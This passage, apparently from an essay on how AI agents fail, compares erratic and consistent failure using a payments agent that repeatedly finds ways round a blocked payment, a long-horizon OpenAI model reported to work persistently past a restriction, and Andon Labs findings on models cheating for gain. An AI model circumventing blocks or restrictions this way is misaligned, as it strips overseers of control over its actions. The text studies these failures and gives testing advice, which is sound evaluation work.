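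If the company scores the agent's method, the agent's average error is 2 and its variance is 0.66, so its error-incoherence is 0.33. If the company scores only whether the agent asked or got round the block, the agent made the same error every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. Both figures are correct, but someone who looked only at the methods might see three unrelated faults and fix them one at a time, and the agent could still find a fourth way round the block.

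OpenAI's long-horizon model seems to have combined erratic and consistent failure in another way. OpenAI found that its models lost track of their instructions as tasks went on, and that this one worked persistently to get past a restriction. Losing track of an instruction can remove a model's reason to stop while leaving its goal in place. Its skilled, persistent work may then look like the pursuit of a wrong aim, even though the failure began erratically.

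The evidence from 2026 therefore doesn't support the expectation that capable systems will mostly fail by accident. It also doesn't contradict the findings of Hägele and colleagues, because they measured how much errors vary on tasks with right answers, while Andon Labs studied what models do when they can gain by cheating. The payments agent may give a different wrong answer each time it processes a difficult invoice, but look for a way around a blocked payment every time.

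A developer can test for both consistent and erratic failures by repeating each situation at least 30 times and recording the agent's aim, its method and the outcome separately. Thirty repetitions are still too few to catch rare misconduct reliably.
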